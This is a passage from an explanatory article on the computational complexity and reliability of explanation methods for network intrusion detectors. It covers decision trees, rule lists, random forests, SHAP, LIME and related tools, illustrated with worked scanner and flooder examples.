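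Barceló and colleagues use this to turn a known hard problem into a question about a neural network. Suppose an engineer wants to monitor as few switches as possible while ensuring that every cable has a monitored switch on at least one end. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. The engineer could build a network with one feature per switch that outputs 1 when every cable is covered. With no switches monitored, the output is 0, and the smallest change that reverses it is the smallest set of switches to monitor. A method that always found smallest changes quickly would therefore solve vertex cover quickly.

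### Why the smallest reason is hard even for a tree

To guarantee a tree's decision, a set of facts has to rule out every leaf with the other decision. Facts differ in how many of these leaves they rule out, and the leaves they rule out can overlap. Checking whether a given set rules out all of them is easy, but finding the smallest set that does is a hard combinatorial problem.

An irreducible reason is much easier to find. A program can start with all the facts and test them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest are still sufficient. With 40 features, this takes 40 checks. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) proves that a program can always find such a reason for a tree in polynomial time.

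The result can depend on the order in which the program removes facts. Suppose a client completes most of its connections, sends few requests and contacts few ports. The first fact is a sufficient reason by itself, because the tree allows any client that completes most of its connections. But the program may remove that fact first, since the low request rate and small port count still guarantee the same decision. It then cannot remove either of those, so it stops with two facts instead of one.

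An operator may not need a guarantee that the reason is the shortest. With 40 features, a program can find a reason of three facts or fewer, if one exists, by checking at most 10,701 sets, which takes little computation. Longer reasons soon require much more, since there are about 848 million sets of exactly ten facts.

Requiring the facts to fix the decision in every case can make reasons too large to be useful, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) notes. Operators can instead accept facts that preserve the decision with a probability of, say, 95%, but such reasons can be harder to find. Adding a fact can lower that probability, so removing facts one at a time no longer works reliably. Earlier work cited in the paper showed that finding even an irreducible reason of this kind is NP-hard for trees, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

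An engineer examining the whole detector may instead want the smallest set of features whose values determine the decision for every possible source. Surprisingly, for trees this set is easier to find than the smallest reason for one decision. Bassan and colleagues showed in 2024 that only one such set is irreducible, so removing unneeded features one at a time always finds the smallest. In the example tree, it contains all three features. The set shows which features can affect the detector's decisions, but not why the detector blocked a particular source.

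### Trees, rule sets and rule lists

Rules can look even simpler than a tree, but they can be harder to answer questions about. The example tree is equivalent to a rule set with two blocking rules and a default:

- If the source completes few connections and has a high request rate, block.
- If the source completes few connections and contacts many ports, block.
- Otherwise, allow.

A matching rule immediately provides a sufficient reason for a block. An "allow" decision has no rule of its own, because it means that both blocking rules failed. A full explanation of why the detector let an attack through therefore has to include at least one failed condition from each rule. The ordinary client completes most of its connections, which makes both rules fail, while its low request rate makes only the first fail and its small port count only the second. With 200 blocking rules, the explanation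 would have to show that all of them failed, and finding the fewest facts that do so is again a hard covering problem.

Blocks can also be hard to explain, because several rules together may make a condition unnecessary. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that blocks sources with few completed connections, a low request rate and few ports. Every source with few completed connections now matches one of the three rules, so that fact alone is enough for a block. A program can discover this only by considering all the rules together.

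In a tree, each source reaches exactly one leaf, so a program can check the leaves one at a time. Rules can overlap, and the program may have to check whether they jointly cover every possible case, which is coNP-complete even when each rule has at most three conditions. This difficulty arises when people or algorithms write or shorten rules independently. Rules copied from a tree, with one complete rule for each path, don't overlap, so a program can still check them one at a time.

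A rule list adds the problem of order. Suppose the operator exempts the company's own vulnerability scanner by putting a new rule at the top:

1. If the source is the company's scanner, allow.
2. If the source completes few connections and has a high request rate, block.
3. If the source completes few connections and contacts many ports, block.
4. Otherwise, allow.

The conditions in rule 3 are no longer a sufficient reason for a block, because the company's scanner also meets them and the list allows the scanner. The reason must also include that the source is not that scanner. It doesn't have to include that rule 2 didn't match, since a match there would also have led to a block. In a long list, an operator who quotes only the rule that matched may leave out many exceptions higher up.

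Ordyniak and colleagues found little difference between rule sets and rule lists overall, but found both considerably harder to explain than trees.

| Task | Decision tree | Rule set or rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Find an irreducible reason | P | coNP-hard, even with at most three conditions per rule |
| Find the smallest reason | NP-hard | NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Find the smallest change | P | NP-hard |

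The paper also shows that if the number of rules is small and fixed, the time needed to find any of these explanations grows only polynomially with the rest of the input. This result is less practical than it sounds, because the proof turns *m* rules into a logical circuit and bounds the circuit's complexity at 3 × 2<sup>3*m*</sup>, which exceeds three billion for ten rules.

A separate result, on finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision, is more useful than the discouraging general one. For each rule with the opposite decision, the method changes the source's features until that rule matches, then tries different changes to stop any earlier rule from matching first. Its running time grows with *a*<sup>*k*</sup> times the square of the model's size, where *a* is the largest number of conditions in a rule and *k* is the largest number of features that may change. If both are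 three, *a*<sup>*k*</sup> is only 27. When a detector's rules are short, an operator can therefore often find out quickly what small change would have reversed a block.

### Large trees and small networks

These complexity results describe the worst case for a whole class of models. They show that, under the usual assumptions, no general method can explain every network efficiently, but not that a particular network is hard to explain. A network with three yes-or-no features has only eight possible inputs, so a program can answer any question about it by trying them all. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future work identify what makes a model hard to interpret in practice. They also don't claim that computational complexity is the definitive measure of interpretability, which most definitions connect with human understanding.

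Some simple decisions also need enormous trees. Suppose a detector should block any source that shows at least 10 of 20 warning signs. A perceptron can do this with a rule that fits in one sentence: give each sign one point and block at 10. A tree has to confirm ten signs before it can block, and each different set of ten needs its own leaf, so it needs at least 184,756 blocking leaves, too many for anyone to read.

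The formal results partly agree. For perceptrons, all three questions are in P, including finding the smallest reason, which is NP-complete for trees. Trees have the advantage on another question, counting how many possible inputs that share certain facts would get a given decision. So neither perceptrons nor trees are easier to explain in general. The strong result in favour of trees applies to networks with hidden layers.

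*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly notes that a person could not work out a decision in their head from a very large number of simple rules, but might be able to with a network that has no hidden layers. Lipton goes further, arguing that neither trees nor rules are intrinsically interpretable, since a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact network.

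Whether a small tree could replace a particular network depends on what the network computes and which tests the tree may use. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies this question, measuring a tree's complexity by its depth. It proves that when the available tests are simple enough, there are only three possibilities: trees cannot approximate the classifier beyond some level of accuracy; they can reach any accuracy, but with no general limit on the depth required; or a single fixed depth is enough for any accuracy and any distribution of data. An example of the first is a tree whose tests all use the same one of two coordinates, which cannot reliably separate the inside of a circle from the outside, however deep it is.

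Engineers who choose a tree so they can explain its decisions therefore also need to control its size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can still work through them. A depth limit of five tests, for example, allows at most 32 leaves, which an engineer could review one by one before turning on automatic blocking.

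## Is the path through a tree the real reason for its decision?

A path records every test that the tree applied, including tests whose results made no difference. The scanner's path consists of few completed connections, a low request rate and many ports. The low request rate didn't contribute to the block, because the tree would have blocked the scanner one test earlier if it had sent 900 requests per second instead of 12. The irreducible reason is that the scanner completed few connections and contacted many ports.

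The extra condition is true, but people can misread it. An analyst who sees a low request rate listed among the reasons for a block might think the detector was checking for slow, stealthy scans. The scanner's owner might conclude that a faster scan would get through.

### Why a different tree doesn't help

An engineer could try to fix this by testing the ports before the request rate. The scanner's path then contains only the two conditions that matter. But the flooder now goes through the port test too, so its path includes the irrelevant condition that it contacted few ports.

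If each test checks only one of the three conditions, every tree for this policy has an unnecessary test on at least one blocking path. The policy has two irreducible reasons for blocking. The flooding reason is few completed connections and a high request rate, and the scanning reason is few completed connections and many ports. If a tree had no unnecessary tests on its blocking paths, each of those paths would consist of exactly one of these reasons. The tree would need one path to block the flooder and another to block the scanner. The source that both floods and scans would meet the conditions of both paths. Since a source can follow only one path through a tree, no such tree exists.

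The proof would not apply to a tree that used a combined test, such as "high request rate or many ports?", but the path would then no longer show which of the two conditions the source had met.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved a general version of this result in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. A tree has no redundancy only if every path is an irreducible reason. This requires the policy to have a set of irreducible reasons that covers every case without overlapping, which they consider extremely unlikely in practice.

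They also proved that all but one of the tests on a path can be redundant, however many features there are. Suppose a detector blocks any source that shows at least one of 20 warning signs. Whatever order a tree checks them in, it has a path on which the first 19 signs are absent and the last is present. That path has 20 tests, but the last sign alone is a sufficient reason for the block.

The order of the tests is often arbitrary as well. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) collected all the trees that came close to the best possible trade-off between accuracy and size on several datasets. For one dataset, on rearrest after prison, they found about 12,800 such trees on average, but only about 2,100 different policies. Each policy therefore had an average of about six trees that always made the same decisions but could give different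 paths for them.

### Removing the unnecessary tests

A program can shorten a path by removing its features one at a time, as in the previous section, and restoring any that are needed for the decision. The steps below show this for the scanner.

| Feature removed | Facts that remain | Can the source now reach "allow"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed connections | Low request rate, many ports | Yes, at test 1 | Restore |
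| Request rate | Few completed connections, many ports | No | Leave out |
| Ports | Few completed connections | Yes, at test 3 | Restore |

One pass is enough. If removing a feature breaks the guarantee now, removing it later would break it too, because even fewer facts would remain.

The shortened reason uses the tree's thresholds ("fewer than 10% completed and more than 50 ports") instead of the scanner's own measurements ("2% completed and 340 ports"), so it holds for every source that follows the same path. An engineer can therefore shorten all the paths once, right after training. With one of the learning programs that Izza and colleagues tested, training took 70 seconds on average and removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds per tree.

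The basic procedure assumes that features can vary independently, which network measurements often can't. Suppose a tree blocks a source only if it sends more than 100 packets and more than 200 connection requests. Every request takes a packet, so the second condition guarantees the first. The procedure keeps both because it allows for impossible cases, such as a source that sends 250 requests in only 50 packets. One version of Izza and colleagues' method can use if-then rules to exclude such combinations.

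### What would have changed the decision

To find the contrastive explanations for a source, a program checks every leaf with the other decision and records the set of the source's features that conflict with the path to that leaf. It then discards any set that contains all the features of a smaller set. The example tree has two leaves that allow traffic. A source reaches the leaf at test 1 by completing more connections, and the leaf at test 3 by having both a low request rate and few ports.

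| Source | Change needed to reach "allow" at test 1 | Change needed to reach "allow" at test 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flooder | Complete more connections | Lower the request rate |
| Scanner | Complete more connections | Contact fewer ports |
| Source doing both | Complete more connections | Lower the request rate and contact fewer ports |

Every entry in the table is a contrastive explanation. Each leaf provides at most one, so there are never more explanations than leaves, and a program can always list them all in polynomial time.

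The path of the source doing both contains only two facts, that it completes few connections and that its request rate is high. An operator relying on the path would tell the owner that changing either one would lift the block. But if the owner lowers the rate from 900 requests per second to 150, the source reaches test 3 for the first time, and the tree blocks it for contacting 340 ports.

Izza and colleagues proved that, in any tree, a change worked out from the path alone may be only part of what is needed. To give correct advice, the operator needs the source's values for all the features, including those the tree didn't test. The detector therefore needs to have measured the port count, even though the decision didn't use it.

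Some changes are also impossible for the person who would have to make them. For example, a monitoring service may need to contact 60 ports to do its job. If the source can't reduce its port count, its only remaining option is to complete more connections. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that lets users add such limits as linear constraints before it looks for contrastive explanations.

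### When one decision has several reasons

The source that both floods and scans has two irreducible reasons for its block, one for each behavior. Shortening its path can produce only the flooding reason, because the path doesn't include the ports. If the program starts from all three facts instead, it finds one reason or the other, depending on the order in which it removes facts.

Izza and colleagues use only the features on the path because, they argue, a reason built from other features gives little insight into why that path leads to its decision. This restriction makes sense for an engineer inspecting the tree, but it is a poor choice for an operator investigating this source, who needs to know about the scan as well as the flood.

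*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) has a medical example with the same structure. A tree returns "yes" for a patient named Susan, who is at least 55, is overweight and has blood type A. Her age and weight are a sufficient reason for the decision, and so are her age and blood type. The paper also gives the "necessary reasons": she is at least 55, and she is overweight or has blood type A. For the source that both flooded and scanned, the equivalent would be that it completed few connections and that it flooded or scanned, which covers both reasons for the block.

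The two parts of this statement match the source's two contrastive explanations. Every irreducible reason includes at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. If a reason left out all the features in one of them, the source could change those features and get a different decision while the reason still held. A program can therefore work out all the irreducible reasons from the list of contrastive explanations.

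However, a decision may have far too many reasons to list. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, show how to build a tree with 41 features and 123 nodes (tests and leaves) in which one decision has more than a million irreducible reasons. Trees learned from data can have the same problem. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, counted 482,185,073,664 such reasons for the classification of one image of a handwritten digit.

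Audemard and colleagues suggest summarising the reasons by labelling a feature necessary if it appears in every irreducible reason and relevant if it appears in at least one. For the source doing both, completed connections are necessary, while the request rate and the ports are relevant but not necessary. A program can identify both kinds of feature from the contrastive explanations, since a feature is necessary if changing it alone could reverse the decision, and relevant if it appears in any of them.

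In their experiments, contrastive explanations were usually much easier to handle than reasons. On a spam-detection dataset, the median decision had 15,712 irreducible reasons but only 50 contrastive explanations, and the median contrastive explanation had just two features. They did not limit tree depth, so shallower trees would probably have fewer of both.

McTavish and colleagues instead rewrite the whole tree as the smallest equivalent set of rules. For the example tree, this gives the rule set from the previous section, with its two blocking rules. Neither rule contains an unnecessary condition, and the source that does both things matches both rules, so the operator sees both reasons.

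The smallest rule set can still leave out valid reasons. Suppose a detector blocks internal machines with many failed logins and external machines that contact many ports. It then blocks any source that has many failed logins and contacts many ports, whether internal or external, but the rule set doesn't need a separate rule for that. McTavish and colleagues therefore also provide a longer form that lists every irreducible reason. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that the rewriting can take exponential time, but a program can remove the redundancy from a single explanation in polynomial time by working directly on the tree.

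Rules from other sources don't automatically have this advantage. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) proves that a matching rule is an irreducible reason if it doesn't overlap with any rule for a different decision and none of its conditions is redundant.

### How common the problem is

Izza and colleagues measured redundancy in trees trained on 67 public datasets. They used the learning programs Interpretable AI (IAI), which is meant to produce readable trees, and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), which is older. They limited the IAI trees to a depth of six, while the ITI trees were deeper on average.

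| Measure | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of paths with an unnecessary feature | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Average share of possible inputs that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |

On the redundant paths, the average share of unnecessary features ranged from 16% to 65% for most trees and exceeded 80% for some.

Some algorithms search for the tree with the best balance of accuracy and size, but even these optimal sparse trees can contain redundant tests. In published examples, between 55% and 75% of the paths had at least one. One of the trees, which classifies positions in noughts and crosses, has a path of five tests, although two features are enough to guarantee the decision.

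The experiments also included the KDD Cup data, a well-known set of labelled network connections for intrusion detection. ITI produced a tree with 269 nodes and 99% accuracy. One path had 23 tests, but each of its 16 irreducible reasons needed only 11 or 12 features. Part of this reduction may come from counting features instead of tests, since ITI often tests the same feature several times on one path. For example, three tests of a flow's duration count as only one feature.

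These figures don't show how many real blocks would come with a redundant explanation. The 37.7% figure gives every possible input equal weight, but most of a network's traffic may follow a few paths. An operator will rarely see the problem if those paths are irreducible, but if one of them is redundant, the same misleading condition could appear in the explanations for thousands of blocks a day.

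### Are trees still interpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving succinct explanations. Their evidence supports this conditional claim, since a path may contain several times as many conditions as are needed to explain the decision, even in a tree designed to be readable.

But a path with redundant tests is still an exact account of what the tree did. Every source that meets the path's conditions gets the same decision, so the path guarantees the result just as the shortened reason does. State and colleagues accept the path as the explanation and call trees transparent unless they are large. An engineer looking for a faulty threshold also needs the full path, because a test that is unnecessary for one source may decide the outcome for another.

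Removing the redundancy also takes little computation. Izza and colleagues say that trees can be called interpretable because a program can efficiently compute rigorous explanations for them, not because their paths are short. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "interpretable". In practice, both positions lead to the same advice, which is to keep the path and shorten it before using it as a reason for a block.

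A more serious difficulty is that even an irreducible reason can be long. An operator who receives 11 conditions instead of 23 tests still has a lot to read, and removing any of the 11 would lose the guarantee.

### Shorter reasons that allow exceptions

A reason can be shorter still if it only has to preserve the decision with a chosen probability. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) calculates that probability by fixing the facts in the reason and finding what share of all possible combinations of the other yes-or-no features get the same decision.

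For the scanner, some of the results are:

| Facts in the reason | Combinations that lead to a block |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Few completed connections | 75% |
| Few completed connections, low request rate | 50% |
| Few completed connections, many ports | 100% |

If the operator accepts a 75% probability, "few completed connections" is enough by itself. Adding the scanner's low request rate reduces the probability to 50%, because a low rate rules out a block for flooding.

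Removing one feature at a time can therefore stop too early. Suppose the operator requires 60% and the program tries the completed connections first, then the ports, then the request rate. Removing either of the first two from the full set lowers the probability to 50%, so the program restores each one. It then removes the request rate and stops with two facts, although one would have been enough.

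Going through the features again would fix this example, but not every case. Arenas and colleagues give a three-feature tree in which removing any single fact lowers the probability below the required 62.5%, but removing all three keeps it high enough.

Finding such reasons is NP-hard for trees in general, but it is easier when an extra warning sign can never turn a block into an "allow", as in the example tree. To explain a block by such a tree, a program can first drop the facts that count against blocking, such as the scanner's low request rate. Removing any remaining fact can then only lower the probability, so removing facts one at a time works again. For other trees, Arenas and colleagues found that general-purpose logic solvers can handle practical cases.

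The probability can be misleading because real traffic doesn't contain every combination equally often. Suppose a server fails and 900 ordinary clients keep trying to reach it while 100 other sources flood or scan. All 1,000 complete few connections, but the tree blocks only 100 of them. In this case, "few completed connections" leads to a block 10% of the time, not 75%. An operator could instead estimate the probability from recorded traffic, but the estimate would change with the traffic.

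Probabilistic reasons can help summarise what a detector mostly reacts to. They are much weaker grounds for blocking an individual source, because its owner could point to 900 others that fit the same description and kept their access.

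## How are forests and neural detectors explained, and how far can those explanations be trusted?

A random forest decides by a majority vote of its trees, so reading one path isn't enough to explain its decision. Suppose a forest has three trees with one test each. The first votes to block sources that complete few connections, the second those with a high request rate, and the third those that contact many ports. The scanner gets two of the three votes, so the forest blocks it. Anyone could read all three trees in seconds, but none of them contains the rule the forest applies, which is to block any source that shows at least two of the three signs.

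Real forests are much larger. In *Learning to Explain Cyberattacks*, Pereira, Moradbeikie and colleagues (2025) trained a forest of 20 trees, each with up to 16 levels of tests, on traffic from smart devices. The forest classified about 91% of the test examples correctly. To summarise it, they merged the tests into a graph and looked for groups of tests that often occur together. The largest group had 331 tests. Many were near-duplicates, such as checks for a header length of at most 21.58, 21.18 or 20.38, so an operator would have no single threshold to quote.

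The graph showed some useful patterns. For example, a test for whether traffic had almost no acknowledgement packets matched 74% of the denial-of-service examples and only 1–2% of the benign ones. Such patterns help an engineer understand the forest in general, but they don't show which votes led to a particular block.

### Why many small trees are hard to explain

A program can check whether some facts determine a single tree's decision by visiting the leaves one at a time. In a forest, each source reaches one leaf in every tree, so the program may have to consider combinations of leaves. A forest of *k* trees with *m* leaves each has up to *m*<sup>*k*</sup> combinations, which is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 100 trees with eight leaves each.

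*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single trees with ensembles that decide by majority or weighted vote.

| Task | Single tree | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency check | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest change | P | NP-complete |
| Count the inputs that keep the decision | P | #P-complete |
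| Shapley values | P | #P-hard |

The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, which can be much harder than finding one. For the first three tasks, tree ensembles fall into the same complexity classes as neural networks, so in the worst case a forest loses the advantage of its individual trees.

Every task in the table stays hard for tree ensembles even when each tree has a small fixed size. Using fewer trees does help, because if their number is fixed, a program can complete every task in polynomial time except finding the smallest reason, and it can still find an irreducible one. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

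Checking every combination of leaves is practical only for ensembles with very few trees. Three trees with 200 leaves each have at most eight million combinations, which a computer can check, but ten such trees can have about 10<sup>23</sup>. These are worst-case figures, and some researchers translate ensembles into logical formulas and use general-purpose solvers, which can often avoid checking every combination.

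### The Shapley value and SHAP

A different approach scores each feature by how much it contributed to the model's output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

Imagine revealing a source's features one at a time and recording how much each changes the output the model would be expected to give. The change depends on which features are already known, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

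*φ*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S* ⊆ *N* \ {*i*}</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* is a set of features that doesn't include feature *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* match the source and the others vary as they do in a chosen set of background traffic. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

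For the scanner, a block counts as 1 and an "allow" as 0. We assume that few completed connections, a high request rate and many ports each occur in half of the background traffic, independently of one another. Before any facts about the scanner are revealed, the expected output is 0.375, because half of the sources complete few connections and three-quarters of those also have a high request rate, many ports or both. The table shows how revealing each fact changes that figure in all six possible orders.

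| Order of revealing | Few completed connections | Low request rate | Many ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, rate, ports | +0.375 | −0.250 | +0.500 |
| Connections, ports, rate | +0.375 | 0 | +0.250 |
| Rate, connections, ports | +0.250 | −0.125 | +0.500 |
| Rate, ports, connections | +0.500 | −0.125 | +0.250 |
| Ports, connections, rate | +0.500 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Ports, rate, connections | +0.500 | 0 | +0.125 |
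| **Average** | **+0.417** | **−0.083** | **+0.292** |

The averages sum to 0.625, which is exactly the difference between the baseline of 0.375 and the scanner's output of 1.

The negative score is useful. Neither the scanner's path nor its irreducible reason shows that the low request rate counted against a block.

But the scores don't include the thresholds of 10% and 50 ports, so the scanner's owner couldn't tell from them how far to reduce the scan. They also don't show that few completed connections and many ports are together enough to trigger a block, whatever the request rate.

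A low score can also be misleading. The source that both floods and scans gets +0.458 for few completed connections, but only +0.083 each for its request rate and the number of ports it contacts. It contacts 340 ports, like the scanner, but its port score is less than a third of the scanner's because the flood alone would have been enough for the tree to block it. An operator might dismiss the scan, yet the tree would still block the source for scanning after the flood stopped.

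### The effect of the background traffic

The scores also depend on which traffic the program uses for comparison. In the next table, the tree and the scanner stay the same and only this background traffic changes. On the quiet network, each sign occurs independently in 10% of sources. In the last row, a server has failed, so 90% of sources complete few connections, while the other two signs remain at 10%.

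| Background | Baseline | Few completed connections | Low request rate | Many ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of sources show each sign | 0.375 | +0.417 | −0.083 | +0.292 |
| Quiet network | 0.019 | +0.522 | −0.018 | +0.477 |
| Failed server | 0.171 | +0.058 | −0.042 | +0.813 |

During the server failure, having few completed connections hardly distinguishes the scanner from other clients, so nearly all the credit goes to the ports. All three rows are correct answers to different questions. The quiet network is the better background for explaining why the tree blocked the scanner and not a typical client, while the server failure is better for explaining why it blocked the scanner and not the other clients that couldn't connect. An operator who keeps the scores as a record of a block therefore also has to keep the background used to calculate them.

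### What TreeSHAP computes

With 40 features, the Shapley formula uses about 550 billion feature sets for each feature. General-purpose methods such as KernelSHAP estimate the result from a sample of those sets. TreeSHAP avoids most of the computation by using the structure of the trees. A review cited in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that TreeSHAP was the dominant method for explaining ensemble detectors in industry.

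The name TreeSHAP covers two algorithms. One of them, interventional TreeSHAP, calculates exact Shapley values in time proportional to the size of the model and the number of background examples, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). The values are exact for one definition of *v*(*S*), which keeps the known features and takes the others from a background source, even if the combination is impossible. For example, the program might combine 250 connection requests from one source with 50 packets from another, although every request takes a packet.

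Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, contrast this with conditional SHAP, which averages only over background sources that share the known values. The two methods give the same values if the features are independent. Otherwise, conditional SHAP can be NP-hard to compute even for a single tree.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the other algorithm, estimates the conditional values from the proportion of training examples that took each branch. The estimate is biased and depends on how the tree is arranged. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that features can rank differently in two trees that compute the same function. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), the same feature has a positive score in one tree and a negative score in an equivalent one.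 Operators should check which version their software uses.

*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains that, for a forest, interventional TreeSHAP calculates the scores for each tree and averages them. This works when the forest's output is an average or a sum of the trees' outputs. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values becomes intractable when the output is instead the class chosen by majority vote.

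The three-tree forest shows the difference. Suppose again that half of the background traffic shows each sign. For the share of trees that vote to block the scanner, the scores are +0.167 for few completed connections, −0.167 for the low rate and +0.167 for many ports. For the forest's final decision, they are +0.333, −0.167 and +0.333. The low rate has as much weight as each of the other facts in the vote share, but only half as much in the final decision. TreeSHAP produces the scores for the vote share, but the operator has to justify the final decision.

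### When the deciding feature scores zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) argues that SHAP can mislead people even when it is calculated exactly. One of its examples is a tree that outputs a number from two features, each either 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. If the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0.

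Suppose an input has two features, both equal to 1, and the first alone guarantees the output, so the second makes no difference. Revealing the first feature raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 when it is revealed first, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 when it is revealed second. These changes cancel, so the first feature scores zero, while the second scores 0.25 despite being irrelevant.

This exact failure can't happen when the output is 1 for a block and 0 for an allow. If one fact guarantees a block, revealing that fact never lowers the expected output, and revealing it first raises the output. But many detectors compute a numerical score before deciding, and TreeSHAP usually explains that score. Even with a yes-or-no output, a feature that appears in no irreducible reason can receive a nonzero SHAP value, as the scanner's low request rate did.

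Létoffé and colleagues propose defining *v*(*S*) through logical reasons instead. Suppose *v*(*S*) is 1 when *S*, a set of the scanner's facts, is a sufficient reason, and 0 otherwise. The completed connections and the ports then score 0.5 each, and the request rate scores 0. These scores match the irreducible reason, but they no longer show that the low rate counted against a block.

### LIME and neural detectors

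Neural networks have no branches for TreeSHAP to use, and Marzouk and colleagues show that calculating exact SHAP values is hard even for quite simple networks, so operators rely on approximations or other methods.

LIME creates many artificial variants of the input and runs the detector on each. It then fits a simple model to the detector's outputs, usually a weighted sum of the features, giving more influence to variants close to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME works with any detector, but the result depends on how it creates the variants. For example, if every variant of the scanner still contacts more than 50 ports, the explanation can't show that the port count matters.

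Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, use a neural network's internals to compare the input with a reference input. Integrated Gradients moves gradually from the reference to the input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature. DeepLIFT traces the differences in the neurons' activity back to the features. The results of both methods depend on the choice of reference, much as SHAP's depend on the background data.

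### Tests on network traffic

All these methods can test a detector on traffic that couldn't exist. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, give examples such as a flow that has TCP flags but doesn't use TCP. They prove that if two detectors produce the same outputs on all valid traffic, an explanation method that tests them only on valid traffic will explain them identically. Without that restriction, the explanations can differ.

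They then built protocol-aware versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and compared them with the standard versions on four intrusion datasets. They tested neural networks, random forests and boosted trees, which gave 12 comparisons for LIME. In six of these, repeated runs of standard LIME always selected the same top features, but with the protocol-aware version the overlap between runs averaged 0.575, where 1 means identical features. The perfect repeatability had therefore depended on how standard LIME generated its artificial traffic.

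However, standard LIME isn't necessarily worse. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also measured faithfulness, as the correlation between a feature's importance and the effect of replacing it with its average value. LIME's correlation changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons. For the neural networks, its average fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's stayed almost the same, at 0.63 and 0.62. Replacing values this way can create impossible traffic, so a low correlation might reflect a problem with the test. Protocol-aware LIME also changed both the sampling and the repair of invalid examples, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

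Different combinations of detector and explanation method produced quite different feature rankings. The average rank correlation between them was only about 0.26 to 0.31 across the datasets, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different detectors, but even for the same neural network, the LIME and SHAP rankings had a correlation of −0.137 on one dataset.

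Other studies reach different conclusions about which method is best. Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, found that DeepLIFT consistently outperformed the alternatives. Their neural network sorted Suricata alerts from a university SOC into important and irrelevant ones, a different task from classifying flows. The explanations also largely matched the features that the SOC's analysts considered important. If the explanations are faithful, this agreement suggests that the network relies on sensible features. But the agreement doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, because a method could highlight sensible features that the network didn't use.

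*HiFi-XAI* (2025) tries to avoid impossible traffic by modelling how features depend on one another. In tests with five anomaly detectors and two datasets, the features it identified consistently affected the detector more than those chosen by SHAP or LIME. A language model then turns the scores into a written explanation, a step that can introduce further errors.

A detector can also produce its own explanations. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) describes a neural network, XSEC, whose explanations were consistently more faithful than those of LIME and SHAP in the paper's tests. But SHAP concentrated importance on fewer features on the network-intrusion data. In *IDSForge*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) go further by using the same rules to detect attacks and explain them.

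### Explaining alerts in analysts' terms

Even a faithful list of scores may not help an analyst who doesn't know what the features mean. Ayush Kumar and Vrizlynn Thing have worked on this problem in several studies. Kumar and Thing (2024) evaluated how explainable four leading neural detectors are, using SHAP and Trustee, which builds a surrogate tree. Pereira and colleagues cite this study to support using several explanation methods, since each can reveal different aspects of a model. In *ExpIDS* (2025), Kumar, Fok and Thing designed a neural detector whose predictions a decision tree could imitate closely.

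Their latest system, EXP-SEC, explains the alerts of neural detectors in terms that SOC analysts already use. Kumar and Thing (2026), in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, divide the work into three modules:

- A forensic module isolates the packets or flow that probably caused the alert, so the analyst knows which traffic to inspect.
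- An explanation module scores groups of related features. The groups can overlap and differ in importance. Packets per second, for instance, could belong to both a traffic-volume group and a timing group.
- A mapping module translates the important features and groups into explanations that use security terms.

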